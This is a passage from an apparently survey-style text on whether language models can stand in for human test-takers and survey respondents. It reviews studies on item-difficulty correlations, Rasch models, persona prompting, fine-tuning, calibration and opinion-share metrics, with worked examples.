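| WordBank | 5,520 children, 680 vocabulary items | 150 | 0.97 | −0.09 |
| Duolingo | 2,640 learners, 2,783 words | 500 | 0.74 | 0.07 |

Duolingo has the lowest ceiling despite having the largest groups. Because more than 87% of its answers are correct, many words have similarly high pass rates, and a little sampling noise can change their order. A score of 0.5 would therefore be a better result on Duolingo than on WordBank.

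### A pool of ten models

He-Yueya and colleagues began with the pool of ten open models that together gave 150 rows of answers. The pool included base models trained only to predict text, chat models, and models specialised in mathematics, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). None of the models was told to behave like a child. The researchers used this pool only on Eedi, because models in 2024 still differed a lot in mathematics, whereas almost any of them would have known every word on a vocabulary list.

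Using a varied pool of models did not help much. The pool agreed with pupils on which questions are hard far less than separate samples of pupils agreed with each other, which was above 0.9. Mixing strong and weak models produces a range of total scores, but a weak model may fail on different questions from a weak pupil.

A later test with more recent models found no better agreement. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, treated 21 models as a class of students, fitted a Rasch model to their answers on four exams, and compared the resulting question difficulties with those from real test-takers. The rank correlation was 0.13 on American medical licensing questions, 0.31 on Cambridge English reading questions, 0.30 on the reading and writing part of the SAT (a US college admission test) and 0.39 on its mathematics part. The SAT difficulties were given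 only as easy, medium or hard, which makes those two comparisons coarser.

The medical questions had another problem. Three quarters of them were each answered correctly by at least 90% of the models. With 21 models, that means at most two wrong answers per question, so these questions share only three possible pass rates. The models' answers therefore hardly distinguish them, however much they differ in difficulty for medical students.

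### Three ways of asking a model to be a pupil

Persona prompting gave better results than the pool. He-Yueya and colleagues used the real data to write a description of each person in a test set. The descriptions listed age, gender and entitlement to free school meals for Eedi; age, sex, ethnicity and the mother's education for WordBank; and country and device type for Duolingo. They compared three prompts.

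- The plain prompt gives the description and the question and asks for an answer.
- The reasoning prompt also tells the model to explain whether it thinks it could solve the problem, given who it is meant to be.
- The structured prompt then tells the model what to do about it. If the described person could solve the problem, the model explains the solution. If the person would probably struggle, it gives a plausible wrong solution and chooses the matching wrong option.

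They ran these prompts on five models: Mistral-7b, Llama-8b, Llama-70b, GPT-3.5 and, in a few conditions because of its cost, GPT-4. The best results at a temperature of 0.7 were:

| Dataset | Best score | Model and prompt | Score divided by ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eedi | 0.58 | Llama-8b and GPT-3.5, structured | 0.62 |
| WordBank | 0.61 | Llama-70b, plain | 0.62 |
| Duolingo | 0.43 | Llama-8b, plain or structured | 0.58 |

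Dividing by the ceiling corrects only roughly for noise in the data, but it suggests that the models did about equally well on the three populations and that Duolingo's lower score is mostly due to its lower ceiling. A temperature of 1 gave similar figures.

On Eedi, the structured prompt worked best for every model tested with all three prompts. It raised GPT-3.5's score from 0.31 to 0.58, probably because a model that normally answers correctly must be told explicitly that it may answer incorrectly. On the vocabulary data, no prompt was best for all models. On WordBank, the plain prompt made GPT-3.5's answers so uniform that the researchers could not fit a Rasch model.

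The choice of 50 questions adds a lot of uncertainty. If we treat them as a random sample of mathematics questions, a correlation of 0.58 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.74. The spreads that He-Yueya and colleagues report for their scores are much narrower (0.02 for GPT-3.5's best result), but these spreads exclude this source of error because every comparison used the same 50 questions. Differences of a few hundredths between models or prompts may not hold on another test.

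Smaller models tended to resemble people more closely, which is the finding that attracted most interest. Llama-8b matched or beat GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all three datasets and beat Llama-70b on two, while GPT-4 scored only 0.20 on Eedi. He-Yueya and colleagues suggest that the training that makes larger models more capable may make them worse at imitating less capable people. The evidence is suggestive at most, because Llama-70b had the best score on WordBank and GPT-4 was tested with only one of the three prompts on each dataset.

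In one experiment on Eedi, He-Yueya and colleagues made the personas more detailed by adding up to five invented traits, including working memory, anxiety about mathematics and parental involvement, but the correlation did not rise. Those traits are of little use in predicting which questions a child would get wrong. In *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) later got much higher correlations on a fractions test by telling newer models which skills each pupil had mastered.

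### Training models on students' answers

He-Yueya and colleagues also tried to teach models the patterns directly by fine-tuning three small base models (Mistral-7b, Llama-8b and Deepseek-7b). Each training text describes a person and then gives some of that person's questions and answers. One WordBank example describes a 26-month-old boy and then lists words, such as "but" and "teddybear", each marked "Incorrect" because he doesn't say them yet. The Eedi texts give the option the pupil chose and then the correct one, so a model could learn which mistakes pupils make and how often.

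The training texts included none of the 50 test items and no people from the test set. To simulate a respondent, the trained model read a description and answered the test items one after another, with its earlier answers in its context.

On Eedi and Duolingo, training on people's answers did no better than the best persona prompt, even though some runs used data from more than a thousand people. On WordBank, training on the answers of a few children was enough to beat prompting. He-Yueya and colleagues suspect that the test words in WordBank were more like the training words. Children learn many words in a fairly regular order, whereas knowing that a pupil got a question about factors wrong may not help much in predicting their answer to a question about brackets.

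The researchers expressed the WordBank result as the number of real respondents the model could replace. They estimated the difficulties of the 50 test words from small groups of real children and found that it took between 10 and 20 children to agree with the test set as well as the model did. Replacing that many children would save a researcher some work, but England's Standards and Testing Agency tries a draft question on about 60 pupils in its first round alone.

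### What the Rasch model adds to pass rates

All these results use item difficulties from a Rasch model, although correlating the pass rates would have been simpler. When everyone answers every item, the Rasch model ranks the items in the same order as their pass rates do.

This follows from the formula. Write θ for a person's ability and b for an item's difficulty. The logarithm of the probability of a correct answer is (θ − b) − ln(1 + exp(θ − b)), and for a wrong answer it is just −ln(1 + exp(θ − b)). Adding these up over a complete matrix gives

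ln P(matrix) = Σ(person's score × θ) − Σ(item's number correct × b) − Σ ln(1 + exp(θ − b))

where the first sum runs over people, the second over items, and the last over every combination of a person and an item. The last sum is the same whatever the answers were. The answers therefore affect the estimates only through each person's total score and each item's total number of correct answers, and it makes no difference which people got an item right.

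Suppose that 90 pupils got item X right and 60 got item Y right, but the software has rated X as harder. If the two difficulties are swapped, the first and last sums stay the same and the middle one changes so that the whole expression goes up, so the original values can't have been the best ones. An item with a higher pass rate must therefore come out easier, and two items with the same pass rate must have the same difficulty. The argument still holds if the software averages over a bell curve of abilities, as it usually does.

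*Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory* (Hambleton and Jones, 1993) reports the same relationship from earlier work by Frederic Lord. When all items separate strong from weak students equally well, as the Rasch model assumes, an item's difficulty falls steadily as its pass rate rises. The two theories also tend to agree on real data, where studies comparing them have often failed to find consistent differences (Progar and Sočan, 2008, *An empirical comparison of Item Response Theory and Classical Test Theory*).

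Lalor and colleagues found small differences between Rasch difficulties and the percentage of networks that got an item right, and attributed them to which items each network had answered correctly. The formula rules out this explanation when the matrix is complete, but the approximate fitting method they used for large datasets could explain the differences.

The objection applies fully to the 2024 study, because its test sets included only people who had answered all 50 items. A rank correlation between pass rates would therefore have given the same result as one between difficulties. The shuffling experiment shows that total scores are not enough, but shuffling also changed the pass rates, so comparing them would have identified the shuffled class just as well.

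Zhou and colleagues had eight model set-ups answer a 15-item test on subtracting fractions that 536 American pupils had also taken. They report the rank correlation between the models and the real pupils for both pass rates and Rasch difficulties, so the two can be compared directly. When the prompts described the pupils' skills, the two correlations differed by at most 0.01 in 15 of 16 comparisons.

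Without those descriptions, the two versions sometimes gave different results. For the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2, the rank correlation was 0.36 with pass rates and 0.08 with Rasch difficulties. Its simulated pupils answered nearly every item correctly. If every respondent passes an item, the probability of the response matrix keeps rising as the item's difficulty falls, so no best estimate exists and the software returns the very low number at which it stopped. The order of such items is close to arbitrary, which probably explains the gap. The pass rate is the safer statistic in this situation.

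Researchers can also compare question difficulty for humans and language models without fitting an IRT model. Säuberli and colleagues propose two checks. One correlates human pass rates with the probability that a language model gives to the correct answer, which doesn't require a matrix of simulated respondents. The other treats the language model as a single test-taker and compares its probabilities with those that an IRT model predicts for someone of a particular ability. *Take Out Your Calculators* describes fitting an IRT model to simulated classes, but only after checking that the simulated pass rates match the real ones. The paper's reason is that the IRT analysis would otherwise be meaningless.

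The Rasch version does have one advantage with complete data, which concerns the shape of the scale. Suppose that people have an average ability of 0 and models an average ability of 3, and that five items are exactly as difficult for both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let everyone in a group have the same ability:

| Difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's pass rate | 88% | 73% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
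| Models' pass rate | 99% | 98% | 95% | 88% | 73% |

The difficulties agree perfectly, but Pearson's correlation between the pass rates is only 0.90, because the models' pass rates are bunched near 100%. The Rasch model corrects for this by stretching that end of the scale. Using a rank correlation or converting the pass rates to log odds before correlating them would also solve the problem. A drawback of the Rasch scale is that it magnifies differences of only one or two answers, such as the difference between 98% and 99% in a sample of 150.

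The case for IRT is stronger when different people answer different items. If a platform gives one item to stronger pupils and another to weaker ones, both items can have a pass rate of 50% even though the first is much harder. If the stronger pupils all have an ability of 1 and the weaker pupils all have an ability of −1, the items' Rasch difficulties would be 1 and −1. The software can put these difficulties on the same scale only if both groups answered some of the same items, or if some pupils answered items from both sets.

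Most data from teaching platforms are incomplete. Eedi's 443,433 answers fill only about a third of the table of 2,287 pupils and 573 questions, and the Duolingo table is about 8% full. He-Yueya and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping only people with complete answers, which limited them to 50 items. An IRT analysis of the incomplete tables could have included many more items.

The same applies to tests that come in several versions. Where an IRT model fits, item difficulties don't depend on which group took the items, and people's ability estimates don't depend on which items they took. Hambleton and Jones list this among the main benefits of IRT. A publisher could give one booklet to children and an overlapping one to simulated respondents and still compare the difficulties. Shared items can also link pass rates from different groups, but the relationship is usually curved, which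 complicates the analysis.

Unlike the Rasch model, some IRT models also estimate each item's discrimination. Two items with the same pass rate may differ in discrimination, perhaps because the wording of one is ambiguous, and researchers could correlate these values between people and language models as well. Estimating discrimination requires more data. Hambleton and Jones recommend more than 500 respondents for IRT in general, compared with 200 to 500 for classical statistics, and the test sets for Eedi and WordBank had only 150.

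He-Yueya and colleagues list using only the Rasch model as their first limitation. They chose it because it is widely used and fitted the Eedi data best, but they suggest that models with several kinds of ability might reveal more. For instance, a pupil can be good at algebra and poor at geometry, which a single ability value does not capture. They also warn that their datasets represent limited populations, such as pupils in England who choose to use Eedi.

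Lastly, they caution that the Rasch model treats a person's ability as fixed while that person answers questions. This is reasonable for an hour-long exam, but people use Eedi and Duolingo to learn, so they may get better from one question to the next. A word that tends to appear late in the Duolingo course could then look easier than it is, because learners know more Spanish by the time they reach it.

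## Too able and too alike: the level and spread of model answers

A difficulty correlation can be close to 1 even when the models get nearly everything right. Suppose that people and models answer five items with these results:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's pass rate | 90% | 75% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| Models' pass rate | 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
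| Difficulty for people | −2.20 | −1.10 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Difficulty for models | −4.60 | −3.89 | −3.48 | −2.94 | −2.20 |

The difficulties come from a shortcut that *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) uses where only pass rates are available. An item with pass rate p gets a difficulty of −ln(p/(1 − p)), which is the Rasch formula solved for difficulty, assuming everyone in the group has an ability of 0.

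The correlation between the items' difficulty for people and their difficulty for the models is 0.999. But 80% of people fail the last item, compared with 10% of the models, and the average pass rate is 57% for people and 96% for the models. A publisher who relied on the models would expect every question to be easy.

### Bias, error and overlap

Bias is the average difference between the two lists, taken here as the models' difficulty minus the people's. In the example it is −3.04. Positive and negative differences can cancel out in an average, so researchers more often report the root-mean-square error (RMSE):

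RMSE = √(Σ(m − h)² / number of items)

where m is an item's difficulty for models and h its difficulty for people. The RMSE in the example is 3.07. Its square splits exactly into three parts:

RMSE² = bias² + (s_m − s_h)² + 2 × s_m × s_h × (1 − r)

Here s_m and s_h are the standard deviations of the two lists, and r is the correlation between them. In the example, the difference in level contributes 9.24 to the error, the difference in spread contributes 0.17, and the imperfect correlation contributes 0.002. Almost all of the error therefore comes from differences that the correlation does not measure.

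An RMSE means little unless the researcher also reports where each scale's zero is set. If zero is each group's average ability, every item looks easier for the more able group, and that difference counts as error. If zero is the average item difficulty, this bias disappears by construction, and the RMSE in the example falls to 0.42.

Estimates can also have a low RMSE without showing which items are hardest. Giving all five items the average human difficulty would produce an RMSE of 1.23, less than half the models' figure. On real questions, too, a lower RMSE doesn't always come with a higher rank correlation. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) compares models' estimates with the real difficulties of questions from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. With the same prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o both reached a rank correlation of 0.33, but their RMSEs were 2.25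 and 3.50. For Gemini, the prompt with the lowest RMSE (1.70) had a correlation of only 0.20.

Bias and RMSE compare items. To compare respondents, one can plot the ability distributions of people and simulated respondents on the same scale and measure the area that lies under both curves. This overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. Two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 3 apart, which is about the difference in level in the example, overlap by 13%. Overlap also falls when the centres agree but one group varies much less than the other.

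### Six models and a class of algebra students

Both problems appear in an experiment from *Leveraging LLM-Respondents for Item Evaluation* by Liu, Bhandari and Pardos (2024). They gave six models the same 20 college algebra questions in a single prompt and collected 150 sets of answers from each model. They compared these with answers from American undergraduates on an online research platform, with at least 99 students per question.

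The researchers first fixed the item difficulties at the values estimated from the students and placed each simulated respondent on the students' ability scale. They then re-estimated the difficulties from each model's answers and compared these with the estimates from the students.

| | Average ability | Standard deviation of ability | Difficulty correlation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.00 | 0.98 | | |
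| GPT-3.5 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 1.90 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 2.27 |
| Gemini Pro | −0.54 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 2.67 |
| Cohere Command R Plus | −0.40 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 4.03 |
| Llama 2 | −1.81 | 0.44 | −0.01 | 1.37 |

GPT-3.5's rank correlation was almost as high as that of a sample of 50 students (0.87 against 0.89), but its RMSE was far higher (1.90 against 0.55). The comparison favors the students because they also belonged to the full group. Llama 2, by contrast, had no correlation but the lowest error of any single model. A list of difficulties that hardly vary can produce this result, as the constant list did in the five-item example.

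GPT-4's average ability exactly matched the students', but the spread of its abilities was less than a third of theirs. If both distributions were bell curves, they would overlap by about 50%. None of the six models came close to the students' standard deviation of 0.98. With only 20 questions, chance alone would spread the estimated abilities of equally able respondents by roughly 0.4 to 0.5, so each model's 150 "students" may not have differed in ability at all.

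GPT-4's error of 2.27 also shows that the difficulties can differ even when the average ability matches. A likely reason is that GPT-4 gave much the same answers every time, which makes the estimated difficulties extreme.

Adding simulated respondents to real ones can improve the ranking of items by difficulty while making the difficulty estimates themselves less accurate. When Liu and colleagues combined human answers with an equal number of answers from a mixture of models, the rank correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.93. But the RMSE also rose, from 0.55 to 0.71, because the combined group was weaker on average, which made every item look harder.

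Most models in this experiment were at or below the students' level, but stronger models are far above it on school tests. Srivatsa and colleagues gave 11 models 489 questions from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. They estimated each question's difficulty from the pupils' pass rates, assuming that the pupils' abilities followed a bell curve, and expressed each model's ability as a percentile of the pupils.

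With no instruction to act as a pupil, Llama 3.1 70B was at the 99.6th percentile in grade 4 mathematics and at the 96th in grade 12. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini was at the 99th and the 95th, and the much weaker Llama 2 13B was at the 64th and the 49th. These percentiles are approximate because the shortcut used to estimate question difficulty treats all pupils as equally able. Even a model at the 50th percentile would match only the average pupil, not the spread among pupils.

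### Overconfidence and temperature

A model can also be too uniform within a single question. Suppose that 40% of pupils choose the correct option and 30%, 20% and 10% choose the three wrong ones, while a model gives the correct option a probability of 97% and each wrong one 1%. The KL divergence, the penalty from reward training, can also measure this difference:

KL = Σ h × ln(h/m)

where h is the share of people choosing an option, m is the model's probability for it, and the sum runs over the options. The divergence here comes to 1.50. A blind guess, with 25% on each option, would score 0.11, so the model that nearly always answers correctly is much further from the pupils than one that knows nothing.

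Säuberli and colleagues found this overconfidence in most of the 18 models they tested, especially the largest. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They answered 549 NAEP items on reading, American history and economics, and 504 reading items from Cambridge exams for people learning English.

They corrected the overconfidence with temperature scaling, raising the temperature until the model's probabilities were as close as possible to the human shares. In the example above, the best temperature is about 6.6. It reduces the odds between the correct option and each wrong one from 97:1 to 2:1, so the probabilities become 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. The KL divergence drops from 1.50 to 0.05.

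The rest of the divergence arises because people choose some wrong options more than others and the model does not. Changing the temperature cannot fix this because it never changes the order of the options. Säuberli and colleagues therefore compared the models with a simple baseline that uses the answer key but not the question. It gives the correct answer the same probability on every item and divides the remainder equally among the wrong options. After temperature scaling, larger models came closer to the human shares than smaller ones. However, only a few very large models did significantly better than the baseline, and only on the Cambridge items for lower-intermediate learners (level B1).

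This was a best case for the models, because the researchers chose each temperature using the same human answers they then tested it on, and chose a separate temperature for every model and every group of items. A publisher with new questions would have no human answers to use for setting the temperature. The scaled probabilities also would not show which wrong options pupils tend to choose, which is one of the things a trial is meant to find out.

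The models matched the human order of difficulty no better. On the B1 items, the correlation between human pass rates and the probability that models gave the correct answer ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 across the models. It was lower and less consistent on the NAEP items. Säuberli and colleagues also used NAEP's IRT parameters to predict how an average pupil would do on each item. In grade 4 history, some models were more confident on the harder items. The correlations were not clearly higher or lower for larger models. The models also resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

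### Do abler models resemble people less?

In 2024, He-Yueya and colleagues found that smaller models often had higher difficulty correlations than larger ones. If this holds generally, progress in AI will make models worse stand-ins for people. In late 2025, Li and colleagues tested more than 20 models and found a more complicated pattern.

As well as having the models take the exams, they asked them to judge difficulty. Each model saw a question with its correct answer and estimated how hard students would find it. The table gives rank correlations with the real difficulties for a few of the models:

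| | Medical licensing | Cambridge English | SAT reading and writing | SAT mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Average of all judges | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Difficulty from models' own answers | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

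GPT-5 is a stronger problem-solver than GPT-4.1 but a worse judge on average. It was the best of all the models on the medical questions, though, and among the worst on SAT mathematics. The weakest models were the worst judges. The table therefore shows large gains in judgement from the weakest models to GPT-4.1 and mixed results after that, rather than a steady decline as ability rises.

Li and colleagues write that difficulty derived from the models' own right and wrong answers matches students "even worse" than the models' judgements of difficulty do. Their figures support this only for the better judges. GPT-4.1's judgements averaged 0.44, compared with 0.28 for the answers, but the average across all judges was also 0.28.

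The models' difficulty estimates also clustered in a narrow range, and they were too low, which means the models overestimated the students' ability. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) similarly reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 often rated difficult items as easy or medium, and suggests that their greater ability is the cause.

Some of GPT-5's poor result was noise. Li and colleagues also asked each model to judge difficulty from the point of view of a weak, an average or a strong student. No single role helped reliably, but averaging a model's estimates over the roles raised GPT-5's score from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.04. The researchers attribute the gains to averaging out random variation rather than to successful role-play.

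The models again agreed more with one another than with the students, and this agreement was greater among the stronger models. Averaging many models therefore has limited benefit, because it removes random errors but keeps shared ones. On SAT mathematics, combining the 14 best judges raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66. On the medical questions, adding weaker judges to the best one made the result worse straight away.

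Newer models are much better judges of difficulty, according to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, from October 2026. The study used 667 questions from the American medical licensing exam and 528 from the PANCE, the certifying exam for physician assistants. Models repeatedly picked the harder of two questions, and a Bradley-Terry model turned about 40 comparisons per question into a scale. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, reached rank correlations of 0.17 and 0.06 on the two exams. Its successor Gemma 4, with 31 billion, reached 0.42 and 0.44. Claude Opus 5, a stronger commercial model, reached 0.44 and 0.49 just by rating each question once.

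When the models took the exams themselves, the most useful were two older models, not the most capable ones. The probability of the correct answer tracked human difficulty best for Mistral Small 3.1 on the medical licensing exam (0.33) and for Llama 3.1 70B on the PANCE (0.39). Gemma 4, the best open judge, reached 0.26 and 0.31 on the same two exams.

Judging how hard a question is and answering it as students do are therefore different tasks, and higher ability seems to help more with judging. A model's judgements are also only weakly related to its own mistakes. Li and colleagues took pairs of questions where a model had answered one correctly and the other wrongly, and checked which it had rated as harder. On average, models rated the question they got wrong as harder in 56% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. GPT-5 did so in 67%. A model that judges difficulty well can help a publisher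 sort new questions, but its ratings do not provide the rows of answers that a response matrix needs.

### Near-perfect scores on Spanish health exams

In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) estimated how low the correlation should be if the same questions are hard for models and people but models are better at all of them. They did this for the January 2026 exams that Spain uses to select specialist trainees in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy.

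Six model set-ups (GPT-5.2 at three levels of reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) answered each question twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a prompt to act as an expert. This gave 12 answers per question. On the 828 questions with complete data, the average pass rate was 62.5% for candidates and 93.2% for models. All 12 answers were correct on 668 of these questions.

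The rank correlation between human and model pass rates was 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.45). With so many perfect scores, the correlation could not have reached 1 even if the order of difficulty had been exactly the same for models and people. García-Hidalgo and colleagues therefore simulated models with the human order of difficulty and a fixed advantage on every question.

An advantage of about 2.1 on the log-odds scale raises a pass rate from 62.5% to 93.2%. With the same advantage, about 85% of models would pass a question that 40% of candidates pass. If the 12 answers were independent, all of them would be correct about 13% of the time, and in those cases the question would look as easy as the easiest ones in the exam.

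The simulation, which included this loss of information, predicted a correlation of 0.63, and none of its 2,000 runs gave a value as low as 0.40. It also predicted about 51 questions that most candidates would get wrong and all 12 model answers would get right, but there were 147. No question was easy for people and hard for the models, but the simulation predicted this too, so it is not evidence of a difference.

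A uniform advantage therefore does not fit the data, and the models must have been especially good at some of the questions that people find hard. The size of the shortfall in the correlation is less certain. The 12 answers came from only four underlying models, which may tend to fail on the same questions. Shared failures would lower the correlation even if the order of difficulty were the same for models and people. García-Hidalgo and colleagues also ran each set-up only once, and the models' training data may have included similar questions. The models received the image-based nursing and pharmacy questions without the images, which made some of them hard for a reason that did not apply to the candidates.

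### Ceilings, knowledge and different mistakes

Ceiling effects clearly explain part of the weak agreement, but the answer probabilities still contain some of the information lost in perfect scores. On the PANCE, the rank correlation with human difficulty was 0.14 for Llama 3.1 70B's right and wrong answers and 0.39 for its probabilities for the correct option. For Gemma 4, the figures were 0.15 and 0.31. But the probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, were almost unrelated to difficulty on both exams, presumably because the answer letter is nearly certain once the reasoning is written.

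Even the highest of these correlations is below 0.4, and the Spanish simulation already allowed for the ceiling, so something else must make the models' answers differ from people's.

One explanation, which Li and colleagues call the curse of knowledge, is that a model that has the answer cannot set it aside. Of the third of medical questions that were hardest for students, 70% were each answered correctly by at least 90% of the models. The figure was 32% on SAT mathematics and lower on the other two exams. Telling models to answer as a weak student made almost no difference. On the medical questions, GPT-5's score fell from 94.6% to 93.9%, and GPT-4.1's rose from 89.5% to 90.6%.

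However, these prompts gave little detail about the weak student, because Li and colleagues deliberately left the models to work out what such a student would get wrong. Zhou and colleagues got much better results on fractions by listing the skills each pupil had mastered. Li and colleagues' experiment shows that a general instruction to be weak doesn't work, but not that able models can't imitate weak students at all.

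Questions can also be hard for people for reasons that affect models much less. A medical student may have forgotten a rare fact that a model reproduces easily. The Spanish exams include 147 questions on which the most popular answer among candidates was wrong (not the same 147 as above, though 77 questions are in both sets). Only 24% of candidates answered these correctly, while 80% of the model answers were correct.

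But in 63.7% of their 672 errors on the Spanish exams, the models picked the wrong option that was most popular with candidates. Candidates who got the same questions wrong would have picked it 64.9% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that models and people may differ more in which questions they get wrong than in which wrong answers they choose. The results for school mathematics are less encouraging. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, the most popular wrong answer among simulated pupils was also the most popular among real pupils on only 31% to 47% of items, even though the order of difficulty matched well, with correlations of up to 0.82.

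That paper also found that most models that were weaker at mathematics simulated pupils better, which fits the curse of knowledge. But *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* concludes that the most informative simulated examinee may need enough ability to take the test properly and enough variation in its answers.

Training can change how model size relates to human likeness. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models to answer at different ability levels and reports encouraging correlations for the larger ones (Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters). It predicts better results as the underlying models improve, but still advises against relying on them for high-stakes exams.

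When tasks differ greatly in difficulty, even very able models can reproduce the human order of difficulty well. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses models' successes and failures to estimate how difficult each task is, then converts that difficulty into the time a person would need. By this measure, leading models from 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 1 to 2.5 hours. The method's estimate of how fast this task length is growing closely agrees with studies that measured people directly.

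Exam questions usually differ much less than that, and small differences are harder to judge correctly. In the medical comparisons, Gemma 4 picked the harder of two questions about 64% of the time overall, but more than 80% of the time when the real difficulties were furthest apart. A publisher could therefore trust such a model more to separate very easy questions from very hard ones than to rank the questions in between.

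## Answer shares on questions with no right answer

Researchers can't calculate pass rates or difficulties for questions with no right answer, such as whether the government should do more to reduce income differences. They can instead compare the share of people who choose each option with how often a model chooses it. This comparison comes first because a model that doesn't match these shares can't match the full pattern of answers across the questionnaire.

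Polling language models became popular in 2023. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) recounts that Argyle and colleagues proposed "silicon samples" that year as a cheap stand-in for varied demographic groups. They used persona prompting to simulate many people and counted the answers. Also in 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA test from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's standing survey panel. They found that the models' answers over-represented some demographic groups and under-represented others. Later researchers narrowed these gaps by describing the target group in the prompt, but did not close them.

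### Measuring the gap on one question

Suppose people rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and a model's answers come out like this:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 0% | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% |

Both rows have an average of 3, so comparing the averages would show no difference. But 20% of the human answers express a strong view, and none of the model's do.

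Total variation is half the sum of the differences between the shares, ignoring their signs:

total variation = ½ × Σ |m − h|

where h is the share of people who choose an option and m is the model's share. Here it is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.4, which means that 40% of the model's answers would have to change for the rows to match. A value of 0 means identical shares, and 1 means that the two have no answers in common.

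Total variation ignores the order of the options. If a model matched the people except that it moved the 40% in the middle to option 2, it would score 0.4. It would also score 0.4 if it moved them all the way to option 1, which is surely a worse mistake. The Wasserstein distance takes this into account by measuring how far the answers have to move. For options one step apart, it is

Wasserstein distance = Σ |M − H|

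where H is the share of people who chose a given option or a lower one, and M is the same share for the model. Up to each option in turn, the people's shares add up to 10%, 30%, 70%, 90% and 100%, and the model's to 0%, 10%, 90%, 100% and 100%. The differences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so the distance is 0.6: on average, each answer has to move 0.6 of a step. The model that moved the middle answers by one step would score 0.4, and the one that moved them by two steps would score 0.8. This measure only makes sense when the options have an order. A list of political parties has none, and "not sure" has no natural place on a scale of agreement.

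The variance ratio compares only the spread of the answers. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 1.2 for the people and 0.2 for the model, so the ratio is 0.17. Some researchers compare standard deviations instead, which gives the square root of that ratio, 0.41. Either way, a value below 1 means that the model's answers vary less than the people's. A ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee a match, because a model could have the right spread around the wrong average.

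It is hard to tell from these numbers alone whether a model is good enough to be useful. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, offer a more practical unit, the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would be equally accurate. For one question it is

worth = Σ h(1 − h) / Σ (m − h)²

The numerator is the expected squared error from asking one random person, and the denominator is the model's squared error. In the example the worth is 0.74/0.20, or 3.7, so asking four people would have given a better estimate than the model. Bang and colleagues average the numerator and the denominator over many questions before dividing, because one question is little evidence about a model.

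### Simulating respondents or asking for the shares

A researcher can get a model's answer shares by simulating respondents one at a time, as Argyle and colleagues did, or by asking the model once what percentage of the population would choose each option. Only simulation produces the rows of a response matrix, but asking for the percentages takes far fewer queries, and researchers have mostly found it more accurate.

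*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2025) compares the two approaches on questions that go beyond politics and measures how well humans do the same task. Models described a group's spread of opinions more accurately than they simulated it.

The difference can be large. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o 100 five-point questions from OpinionQA. When the model answered each question as 100 different personas, described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, the average total variation from Pew's results was 0.46. When they asked it to state the percentages, the average was 0.22. Stating the percentages was still more accurate when they chose the personas to match the people who had actually answered. Neither result is precise. On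 the example question above, three randomly chosen people would miss the population's shares by 0.47 on average, and 12 people would miss them by 0.22.

The simulated respondents did badly largely because their answers hardly varied. Jang and colleagues ran each of 100 combinations of a persona and a question 50 times, and in 57% of the combinations the answer was the same every time. A persona with six traits describes many people who disagree with one another, so its answers should vary even if one real person's would not.

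GPT-4o also failed at much simpler tasks that required random answers. When told to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A in all 200 calls. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls. Raising the temperature can in principle correct overconfidence, but the highest setting available was 2. On some of these tasks, the model's scores for the top two answers were so far apart that a 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17.

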